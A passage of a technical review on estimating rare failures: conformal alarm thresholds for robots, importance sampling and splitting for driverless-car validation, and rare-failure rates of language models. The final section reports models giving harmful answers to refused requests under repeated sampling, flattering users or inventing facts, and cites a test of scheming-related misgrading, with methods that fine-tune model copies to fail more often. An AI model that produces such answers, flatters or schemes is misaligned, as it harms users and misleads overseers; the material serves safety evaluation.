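| Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms | Average detection time, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varying, calibrated on whole runs | 72% | 16% | 47% |
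| Varying, set separately at each step | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The study's headline detection rate comes from the last threshold, which has no guarantee. It adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average score at each step, without adjusting for the number of steps in a run. It could still be the better choice for a robot that might injure someone, because it catches more failures and does so earlier.

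Even the two thresholds that should have limited false alarms exceeded their average target of 5.5%. Römer and colleagues attribute this to test runs under changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. They had also trained the unfamiliarity score on the same successful runs they used for calibration. A network's errors tend to be smaller on its own training data, so the threshold was too low for new runs. On the real tasks they had only ten successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 9.1%.

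### When successful runs look different

Changed conditions can make almost every successful run set off the alarm. When Xu and colleagues moved a camera by 10 centimetres in the middle of simulated runs, thresholds from normal runs still worked well. On real robots, they started with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green one. With thresholds from normal runs, some scores then flagged nearly all the successes. Recalibrating on successes from the new conditions helped, but someone first has to notice the change and record those runs. Many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures.

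SAFECAST tries to prepare for such changes before they happen. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, ran robots with extra objects in the scene or reworded instructions, and added these runs to the data for both the score and the threshold. The score is a risk estimate trained on labelled failures, but the threshold still comes from successful runs only. The table compares this with using normal runs alone. It gives F1 scores averaged over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, for policies that follow written instructions:

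| Policy | Always predict failure | Normal runs only | With changed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The changed runs helped in every case, but for π0 on a real robot, an alarm that always went off would have had a higher F1 score. The average also covers targets as high as 90%, and so includes many thresholds that nobody would use. At a target of 10%, the F1 score for π0 on the real robot was 0.30. About 58% of the test runs failed, so this score means the alarm caught roughly a fifth of the failures.

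Adding more kinds of change, such as different lighting, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee. Restoring it would require calibration runs that contain each kind of change as often as it occurs in use, and engineers seldom know those frequencies in advance.

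Unusual inputs may become less useful as warnings of failure as robots learn to handle more situations. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that such inputs are unreliable warnings for policies trained on large, varied datasets. They measure how much several versions of the policy disagree about the next movement. This method raised the accuracy of failure detection by 8 percentage points over existing methods.

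### Conformal thresholds in driving

A driverless car can use conformal thresholds to allow for errors in its predictions of where pedestrians will move. Engineers compare past predictions with where pedestrians actually went, and find the distance that 95% of the errors fall within. The car then stays at least that far from each predicted position. In 2023, Lars Lindemann and colleagues built a planner that works this way and tested it in a driving simulator, at an intersection full of pedestrians.

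The car has to avoid a collision at every moment its plan covers, and a plan usually covers many. If the engineers divide a 5% error limit equally over 20 time steps, each step gets 0.25% and needs at least 399 recorded paths. They need at least 19 if they instead scale the errors at each step and take the largest scaled error along each path, as with a robot's run. Both methods assume that pedestrians behave as they did in the recordings, but people may step back or speed up in response to the car, and a more cautious planner changes how they respond.

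Engineers can use a similar threshold to limit how many pedestrians a car overlooks. An object detector gives each candidate object a confidence score, and the engineers set the threshold low enough that the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians in a labelled set. This requires labelled pedestrians, which are plentiful, rather than labelled crashes. However, if the detector proposes no candidate for more than 5% of pedestrians, no threshold can reach the target. The 95% is also an average over all pedestrians, so the detector could still miss many people at night.

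Neither threshold limits how often the car drives into danger without a warning. In 2021, Rachel Luo and colleagues calibrated a driver-warning system on unsafe situations to limit the share that occur without an alert. A limit of 5% requires about 20 such situations. A company with too few real examples could use simulated ones, but the guarantee then covers real driving only as far as the simulation matches it.

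A driverless fleet produces enormous numbers of successful trips for calibrating an alarm, but it needs a much stricter limit on false alarms than a laboratory robot does. If a fleet drives two million miles a week in trips of five miles, a 5% limit allows 20,000 false alarms a week. A limit of one trip in 10,000 allows 40, and calibrating the alarm to that limit takes at least 9,999 successful trips.

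### What breaks the guarantee on the road

Consecutive video frames are not independent, because they often show the same people. A pedestrian who is visible for ten seconds appears in 100 frames at ten frames per second, so 1,900 labelled frames may show only 19 people. The true error rate can then be far from its target, because the threshold depends on which 19 people were recorded. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on one score per pedestrian or trip, such as the worst. The guarantee then applies to a whole encounter or trip, and it requires new ones to be about as long as those in the calibration data.

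If the mix of trips changes after calibration, the limit on false alarms rises, just as guaranteed coverage falls. If it never snowed during calibration, there is no limit on false alarms for snowy trips.

Engineers can respond by adjusting the threshold continually, an option that Xu and colleagues suggest for robots. In a method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published in 2021, the error level used to set the threshold changes after every case:

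α_next = α_now + γ × (target − error),

where error is 1 after a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. False alarms lower α, which raises the threshold. The long-run rate approaches the target however conditions change. With γ = 0.01 and a 5% target, the average over 10,000 successful trips is within one percentage point of it. But the car could still have many false alarms in the first week of snow and very few in the dry months that follow. The method also needs to know which alarms were false.

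A software update can void the old threshold's guarantee, even if the roads stay the same and the new software is safer. The update may change how the car drives, and if the score depends on the policy's internal representation, it may also change the scores for identical scenes. Recalibration requires only successful trips, but they have to come from the updated car.

The alarm can also distort those new data. Suppose each alarm hands control to a person, and the company recalibrates only on trips the car finished alone. Those trips exclude every trip that would have succeeded but set off the alarm, so the new threshold is lower than the old one. If each round removes the 5% of remaining successful trips with the highest alarm scores, the actual false-alarm rate reaches about 23% after five rounds. To prevent this, the company could run the alarm silently on a random sample of supervised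 trips, where the safety driver takes over only when necessary, and calibrate on every success in that sample.

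## Importance sampling in autonomous-vehicle validation

A company with a good failure alarm still has to find out how often its cars fail. Serious failures are so rare that counting them on the road takes hundreds of millions of miles. In a simulator, engineers can make dangerous situations common and then use importance sampling to estimate how often failures would happen in ordinary traffic. This can cut the number of test runs by a factor of a thousand or more, but the resulting estimate can be far too low even when it looks precise.

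### What road miles can establish

Human drivers have about 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles, the benchmark given by Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*. If a driverless fleet covers n miles without a death, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. Setting this limit equal to the human rate gives

n = 3 / (1.26 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 238 million miles.

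Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made this calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Measuring a fatality rate to within 20% requires about 96 fatal cases, or 7.6 billion miles at the human rate. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quote Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles.

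Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are barely enough for the easiest of these comparisons. Human drivers would have had about 3.4 fatal cases over that distance, with a 3% chance of having none. Minor crashes provide much more evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* that Michigan had about three crashes of any kind per million miles between 2016 and 2021. At that rate, there would be about 810 crashes in 270 million miles, enough to measure the rate to within 7%.

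Crashes with serious injuries fall in between. Waymo reports 95% fewer of them than human drivers would have had. If human drivers would have had 60, for example, Waymo's cars had three. Three crashes are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 85% to 99%, so the cars would clearly have fewer of these crashes than human drivers, but how many fewer would be uncertain. The total also combines many versions of the software, and the latest has driven only some of those miles.

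### Reweighting the failures

A simulator removes the danger of testing but not the rarity of failures. If a run fails with probability P, the relative error of the estimated failure rate (its standard error divided by the true rate) is

√((1 − P) / (nP))

after n runs. With P at 1 in 100,000, a relative error of 10% takes ten million runs.

Importance sampling draws the runs from a proposal distribution q, which makes failures more common than they are under the ordinary distribution p. Each failure then counts with a weight that corrects for this:

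w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{xᵢ fails}.

Here x describes everything random in a run, such as the positions and movements of the other cars. The estimate is right on average because q cancels:

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) × 1{x fails} = Σ p(x) × 1{x fails} = P.

This holds only if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p.

Seeing more failures in simulation doesn't always improve the estimate of the failure rate. The car in the running example fails in 10% of its actions beside large white vehicles, which make up 1% of its driving, and in about 0.1% of its actions elsewhere. Suppose engineers raise the share of large white vehicles to 50% in simulation. A failure beside a large white vehicle then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure elsewhere has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 10,000 simulated actions, the engineers would see about 505 failures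 instead of 20. The relative error would still be 22%, as with ordinary driving, because about half of the failure rate comes from actions away from large white vehicles, and the estimate of that half would now depend on about five failures instead of ten.

The general formula makes the trade-off explicit:

relative error = √((E_q[w² × 1{failure}] / P² − 1) / n).

The expected value of the estimate is 0.002 whether large white vehicles make up 1% or 50% of the simulated driving. Its relative error is lowest, at 17%, when they make up about 9%.

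The ideal proposal contains only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur:

q*(x) = p(x) × 1{x fails} / P.

Every run would then fail and have a weight of exactly P, so one run would give the answer. Engineers can't use this proposal because calculating the weights requires P, the number they want to find. In practice, they try to approximate the proposal.

To judge how close they are, engineers estimate the relative error from the weights they have drawn. They can also calculate the effective sample size of the failures,

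(Σ w)² / Σ w².

The 505 failures in the example carry as much information as 20 failures from ordinary driving. A third check is whether the weights of all runs, including the safe ones, average about 1.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method starts from a family of distributions, such as bell curves with different centres, and moves towards the failures in stages. It needs a risk score for each run, for example how close the car came to a collision. At each stage it does three things:

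1. It draws runs from the current proposal and sets a cut-off that the riskiest 10%, say, exceed.
2. It weights those runs by p/q, so that they count as often as they would in ordinary traffic.
3. It chooses the member of the family that gives these weighted runs the highest likelihood.

The last step maximises

Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{xᵢ exceeds the cut-off} × ln q_θ(xᵢ),

where θ stands for the settings of the proposal, such as its centre. Once the cut-off reaches the level of actual failure, this is a sample-based way to bring q_θ as close as possible to the ideal proposal.

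Suppose that the only random quantity is how sharply the car ahead brakes, that it follows a standard bell curve, and that a crash happens when it exceeds 4. The true probability is about 1 in 32,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the method would typically proceed like this:

| Centre of the proposal | Cut-off | Weighted average above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
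| 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

Each average becomes the centre of the next batch. In a final batch of 1,000 runs centred at 4.23, about 59% crash, and the estimate has a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need about seven million runs for that precision, while this method used 4,000.

### Multilevel splitting

A bell curve may be a poor description of the failures in a complicated simulation. Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a family of distributions. It treats a rare failure as a chain of less rare steps, each more dangerous than the one before:

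P = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

Norden and colleagues use a version that sets the levels as it goes. The method draws N runs from ordinary traffic and sorts them by a safety score. It replaces the safest runs with copies of the rest, then changes each copy at random. It accepts only changes that keep the run within the current level, at rates that preserve the probabilities of ordinary traffic (a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo). It repeats this until the level reaches failure, then multiplies together the shares of runs that passed each level.

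If every round keeps the most dangerous 10% of runs, five rounds reach a probability of 1 in 100,000. With 1,000 runs in each round, the relative error would be about 21% if the altered copies were independent. Plain sampling would need 2.2 million runs for the same error. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the failure probability, so the advantage increases as failures get rarer.

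In practice the copies are not independent. If the random changes are small, the whole final sample may descend from a few early runs and stay near them. The method can also miss a failure region if the runs leading to it look safe until the last moment, because it discards those runs before they reach it.

### A confident estimate of half the truth

Both methods can miss a failure region without any sign of trouble. Suppose a car can fail in two regions, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per run, so the true rate is 2 in 100,000. The proposal puts half its runs in one region, devotes the other half to ordinary safe driving and almost never reaches the second region. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 fail, each with a weight of 0.00002, so

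estimate = 5,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

reported relative error = √(0.5 / (0.5 × 10,000)) = 1%.

The estimate is half the true value, but its error appears to be only 1%. The other diagnostics don't reveal the problem either. The effective sample size is 5,000 because all the failures have the same weight. The missing region lowers the average weight by only 0.00001, which is too little to detect when chance alone moves that average by about 0.01.

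A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the ordinary distribution. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses such a mixture to limit the weights. If 10% of the runs come from ordinary traffic, q is never less than a tenth of p, so no weight can exceed 10. But in the example, 10,000 runs would include only 1,000 ordinary ones, with an expected 0.01 visits to the missed region. The estimate would still be half the truth about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time a single failure with a weight near 10 would push it to 50 times the truth. These errors cancel on average, so the method is unbiased, but a company that runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

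Dietrich and colleagues use the limit on the weights to derive an upper bound on the failure rate that holds with confidence 1 − β:

P ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / n) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes and W is the largest possible weight. With W = 10 and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.0086 in the two-region example, 430 times the true rate. The bound is valid because it allows for failures that the proposal has missed. But 10,000 ordinary runs without a failure would support a much lower limit of 0.0003, and it would take about 4.3 million runs to bring the last term down to the true rate. Importance sampling did better in Dietrich and colleagues' test of automatic braking, where the bound approached the true rate roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for ordinary sampling.

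*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of underestimation can happen even with a single random variable. For example, failures might occur when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −3.6. A proposal distribution centred at 4 samples the upper region (probability 0.00003) but almost never the lower one (probability 0.00016), so the estimate settles at about a sixth of the true failure probability. As failures get rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially while the reported error stays modest.

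The problem also appeared in a two-dimensional test with two main failure regions. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve underestimated the failure probability by about half, although its own error estimate was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the probability by 30–40%. The cross-entropy method did well with two bell curves, but engineers testing a real car don't know how many they need. In another test, where failures surrounded the safe region on every side in five dimensions, even proposals with 25, 50 or 75 bell curves gave estimates that were too low.

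### An upper bound instead of an estimate

Arief and colleagues propose Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation), a method whose estimates of failure probability err on the high side. It relies on an assumption they call orthogonal monotonicity: if a disturbance causes a failure, so does any disturbance at least as extreme in every respect. Suppose a car stops in time when the car ahead, 20 metres away, brakes at a certain rate. The assumption implies that it would also stop in time if the gap were wider and the braking gentler. One safe run therefore rules out failure in every situation that is milder in both respects.

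Deep-PrAE first collects runs near the boundary between success and failure, for example with the cross-entropy method. It then treats everything outside the safe runs' boxes as a possible failure. This region includes every real failure, so its probability can't be lower than the true failure rate. But its jagged edge makes it hard to sample efficiently, so Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to separate failures from successes and adjusts the network's cut-off until every situation it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.

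The method then finds the most likely point in this smoother region, sets aside the part of the region that this point covers, and repeats the search on the rest until nothing is left. The proposal includes a bell curve centred on each of these points, so it covers every part of the region. Importance sampling then estimates the region's probability. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is an upper bound on the failure rate.

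In the driving test, a simulated car followed another for 60 seconds while the leader changed its throttle at random every four seconds. None of 10,000 ordinary runs ended in a crash. Deep-PrAE needed 42 bell curves, while a version that used the jagged boxes directly needed 5,644. Arief and colleagues calculate that about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. Nobody knows the true rate in this test, so it's impossible to tell how far above it the bound was. In a test with a random walk, the bounds were up to 2.5 times the true value.

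The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption. In the driving test, the following car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a short formula for keeping a safe distance. Arief and colleagues checked the assumption for this test by plotting pairs of the first five of the 15 throttle changes, and the crashes in those plots were consistent with it. Real traffic often breaks the assumption. For example, a car may hit a pedestrian who walks into the road but miss one who runs, because the runner is already across when the car arrives. If engineers treat a faster pedestrian as more extreme, a test in which the car misses the runner would lead them to wrongly rule out a crash with the walker.

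An upper bound is also inconvenient for comparing two versions of a car whose failure rates are close. In 2022, Arief and colleagues therefore proposed Deep IS, which uses the neural network's own boundary without widening it. They report that it needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, and that the saving exceeded a factor of 600 for a traffic-sign classifier. But Deep IS loses the protection against missed regions, because the network may not have learned all of them.

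### Crash rates for complete driving systems

Norden and colleagues used multilevel splitting in 2019 to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system from Comma AI. They ran its software in simulated highway traffic and treated it as a black box, using only a safety score from each run. They estimated one failure every 1,250 miles, with about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

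OpenPilot had already driven more than ten million miles on public roads, which would have included about 8,000 failures at the estimated rate. Norden and colleagues mention a lack of publicly discussed incidents. This neither contradicts nor supports the estimate, because a human driver supervises OpenPilot and can take over before a failure becomes a crash.

Simulations of whole trips present a further problem because the weight of a trip is a product over all its time steps:

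w = product over steps of p(action | situation) / q(action | situation).

Small mismatches at each step compound. If each step multiplied the average squared weight by 1.05, 100 steps would multiply it by about 130, and the test would need roughly that many times more runs. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning to deal with this. Simulated cars learn when to drive dangerously around the car under test, and their training leaves out the many moments that don't affect safety. The researchers reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

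Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe a testing programme that changes the behaviour of only one surrounding car at a time. At each step, they give every possible manoeuvre a criticality score:

criticality = probability of the manoeuvre in ordinary traffic × estimated chance that it causes a crash.

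Suppose a neighbouring car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in sharply, which would cause a crash half the time, and a 1 in 100 chance of cutting in gently, which would cause a crash one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances for each manoeuvre gives a criticality of 0.00005 for the sharp one and 0.00001 for the gentle one, so the test favours the sharp one by five to one. The test alters the behaviour of only the car with the highest total criticality. The other cars drive normally and contribute a factor of 1 to the weight, as does every moment when no manoeuvre is critical.

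The testers can't inspect the software in the car under test, so they estimate the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver. This could hide failures peculiar to the software. If the software mishandles a situation that any human would find easy, the testers won't sample that situation more heavily, and the failure will turn up only as often as it would in ordinary traffic.

Liu and colleagues applied the programme to Autoware.Universe, a free driving system popular with researchers. They estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate, from about 3,500 laps of a simulated test site, which took 936 hours of computing. A system this unreliable is an undemanding test of importance sampling, because plain simulation would produce a crash about every 330 miles, compared with every 330,000 miles at the human rate.

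The laps also exposed specific faults. When another car edged into a small roundabout and the two cars were in a particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. The developers fixed the error after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, and it did not account for red lights when predicting other cars' movements.

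The programme also separately tests 14 basic skills, and a single collision in any case means failing that skill. The test concentrates on difficult but manageable situations and doesn't produce a crash rate. Autoware passed six skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, and it failed the unprotected left turn because it collided in under 3% of cases. On a physical test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed all five cases for each of two skills. Five passes out of five rule out only failure rates above about 45%, so Liu and colleagues present this part as a demonstration that the method works with real cars.

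### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Many testing methods search for failures without calculating importance weights. Their results can help engineers repair a system, but the share of runs that fail during a search is little guide to the failure rate in ordinary use. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) compared three methods on five problems with up to 1,200 random quantities per run, and showed that this share also doesn't indicate how thorough the search was.

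Their own method trains a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) to produce disturbances that lead to a requested level of danger. It tests the disturbances in simulation, keeps the more dangerous ones for further training, and repeats this until it reaches actual failures. They compared it with the cross-entropy method with two bell curves and with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely disturbances that cause a failure. The table gives the results for a simulated spacecraft landing and an F-16's ground-avoidance system. Coverage here means the share of real failures that have a generated failure close by.

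| Method | Lander: runs that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: runs that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 0% | – | 42% | 34% |

Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs, but nearly always in the same way. An engineer who fixed that fault would have missed most of the others. Delecki and colleagues could measure coverage only because they had also collected 1,000 failures of each kind by plain sampling. For the lander, which fails about once in 1.8 million runs, this took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

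Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two of these methods on a commercial planner for driverless trucks. In their simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position.

| Method | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% |
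| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion | 300 | 3.1% |

The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of plain runs, so methods tried only on that model may never have been tested on rare failures.

Adaptive stress testing reached 94.6% with sequences of position errors that were far less likely, under the assumed error distribution, than those the diffusion model found, so the figure doesn't mean the truck is dangerous. Of the nine collisions in the diffusion runs, four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck could react, and Warner and colleagues count the other five as planner failures. The only evidence about the collision rate comes from the 2,000 plain runs, which put it below about 0.15% for this one manoeuvre. That limit assumes deliberately pessimistic position errors, with a typical size along the road of one metre plus 2% of the distance.

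A search can still improve an estimate of the rate. If it finds a failure that the proposal distribution would produce much less often than ordinary traffic does, the proposal probably leaves out a region. In the two-region example, a single failure from the second region would expose the problem that all the diagnostics missed. Engineers could then add that region to the proposal and estimate the rate again.

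The difference also matters for training a failure model. Failures from a search are not a random sample of real ones, so correcting for the overall prevalence would not repair the model's probabilities. With importance sampling, engineers can give each run its own weight in training. They can also estimate the failure rate of a particular region:

P(failure | region) = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × 1{xᵢ fails in the region} / P(region).

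In the example with large white vehicles, 500 weighted failures would bring the estimate of the region's failure rate within about 8% of its true value, even though the same runs would not improve the estimate of the overall rate.

### What the weights cannot correct

The weights convert the results back to the traffic engineers assumed, which may differ from real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are twice as common on the road as in the model, their contribution to the estimated crash rate will be half what it should be, however many runs the engineers add. The reported error would not reflect this mismatch. Small errors also multiply over time. A model that understates the probability of each of 100 successive actions by 1% understates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of 2.7.

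Liu and colleagues try to limit such errors by adjusting how likely each simulated driver is to temporarily overlook one of the six nearest vehicles, until the simulated mix of crashes matches police records. The simulation then produces 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan data. This close match is encouraging, but the adjustment is meant to produce this kind of agreement. The comparison also concerns crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car.

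If better traffic data become available, engineers can often recalculate the weights and keep the old runs, but only for situations the simulation included. A traffic model without school buses assigns zero probability to a car setting off while a bus's stop arm is still out, so no choice of proposal or weights could have revealed Waymo's problem.

Errors in the simulator are harder to correct, because reweighting can't turn a safe run into a crash. If the simulated brakes work slightly better than real ones, some real crashes will appear as near misses and count as zero. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the exact positions of all surrounding vehicles instead of camera images, so their estimate excludes every crash that would start with a failure to see something. They describe the gap between simulation and reality as one of the biggest challenges for this kind of testing, and Warner and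 colleagues don't explore it.

Engineers in industry share this concern. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with 21 practitioners at one long-established carmaker. Five of them rated 12 open questions about testing on a scale from 1 to 5. The question about the credibility of simulations scored 4.20. Only two questions scored higher, at 4.40, and both concerned systems in which a single neural network handles everything from camera images to steering.

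The researchers then presented 17 studies on testing such systems, 16 of which generate dangerous scenarios. The one that estimates a failure probability uses subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting. The practitioners said their company already used similar techniques, but that scenarios with many random quantities remained a serious limitation. They doubted that some of the generated scenarios could happen on a real road, and asked for a common way to compare the methods. Many of the company's test scenarios are recordings of past drives that engineers can't freely modify. Engineers can't apply importance sampling to these recordings until they can change what the other road users do.

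## Estimating rare failure rates of language models

Importance sampling for driverless cars depends on a traffic model that may be wrong, but testers of language models avoid part of this problem. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who can read these probabilities can calculate exactly how likely the model was to write a given answer. Testers can therefore estimate how often a model fails on a particular prompt, even if it fails only once in 10,000 answers. How often it fails in use also depends on what people ask, and testers still have to make assumptions about that.

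### One prompt or many

Let Q(c) be the chance that a sampled answer to prompt c is a failure. The overall failure rate averages this chance over prompts:

overall rate = Σ P(c) × Q(c),

where P(c) is the share of all prompts in use that are c. A failure model would try to predict Q(c) for each prompt.

Suppose model A fails on 0.1% of its answers to every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest. Both have an overall failure rate of 0.1%. If testers sampled one answer to each of 10,000 random prompts, they would see about ten failures from either model. If they instead sampled 10,000 answers to a single prompt, they would almost certainly see model A fail, but they would see model B fail only if they happened to choose one of its bad prompts.

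Testers often report that they saw no failures. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) object that "zero is not a rate". In one of their examples, a test of OpenAI's o4-mini after training against scheming found no misgrading in 2,800 sampled runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or roughly 1,000 failures in a million runs. Two models that both score zero also can't be ranked.

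Tests with a single answer per prompt can also hide a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. They first took one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

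| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer across 10,000 samples, not the share of answers that were harmful. A request with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer on each sample has a 63% chance of producing at least one across all of them, so the figure mostly counts requests with a risk per sample of about one in 10,000 or higher.

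An LLM judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good judge will make mistakes over 10,000 answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 7,400, a model that never gave a harmful answer would also score 74%. But Olmo-3-7B scored only 17.9% with the same judge. If the judge's false-alarm rate is similar for all five models, it is at most about one in 50,000, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama-3.1-8B's score.

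### Sampling from a more failure-prone model

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate Q(c) with fewer samples. Their proposal distribution is a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often. As in the driving tests, they weight each failure, here by the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sampled answers are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely under the proposal as under the original model. Each then counts as 0.001, and the estimate is 100 × 0.001 / 1,000, or one in 10,000.

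The weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can vary enormously for long answers. Angell and colleagues therefore let the modified copy influence only the first t tokens. The original model writes the rest, which have a ratio of 1. For the first t tokens, they can also blend the two models' probabilities. If the original model's share of the blend is m, no token's ratio can exceed 1/m and no answer's weight can exceed (1/m)ᵗ. With an equal blend over ten tokens, the largest possible weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. They use the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the prompts to choose the strength of the modification, the blend and the switching point, then apply the same settings to all the prompts.

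The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where the model failed by flattering the user or inventing facts. It saved the most samples on flattery, which was the rarer failure.

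The comparison is less reliable for the rarest failures because the reference values come from only 10,000 direct samples. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 samples, and a single occurrence is compatible with a probability anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Angell and colleagues also excluded prompts whose reference value was zero. A prompt with a true risk of one in 100,000 therefore has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high.

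Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested much rarer events. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Their analysis separates two sources of error:

relative error = √(((1 + D) / r − 1) / n).

Here n is the number of samples, r is the share of the copy's outputs that are failures, and D is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average. If half of 1,000 outputs are failures and the failures have equal weights, so that D is 0, the relative error is 3%. If D is 9 instead, the error is 14%. Pushing the copy harder toward failure raises r but can also raise D, because the copy may concentrate on the few kinds of failure that are easiest to produce.

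Their models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events they studied had probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best check the results, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over these events. That is precise enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but not to show whether an update halved the risk.

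### Extrapolating from common failures

Reichherzer and colleagues measure failures where they are common and extrapolate to where they are rare. Their method, ALE (Amplify, Locate, Estimate), applies when developers have fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to make a failure less common. It uses a series of model versions along a scale α, with the fine-tuned model at −1 and the model before fine-tuning at 0. Failures should become more common as α rises above 0.

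In the main example, the model Qwen3-8B completes a line of code that compares two secret passwords or keys. The completion counts as a failure if it uses a plain comparison, which can leak information through its timing, instead of one that takes the same time for all inputs. Two thousand rollouts usually contain no failures, before or after fine-tuning, so measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand rollouts.

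Over part of the scale, the logarithm of the failure rate P rises in an almost straight line. With a measurement at α and the slope s, the rate at another point β is roughly

ln P(β) = ln P(α) + (β − α) × s.

In May 2026, Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri published a similar method that finds the slope from labelled measurements at several points. ALE needs only one. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs y, so

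s = (1/P) × Σ p(y) × d ln p(y)/dα,

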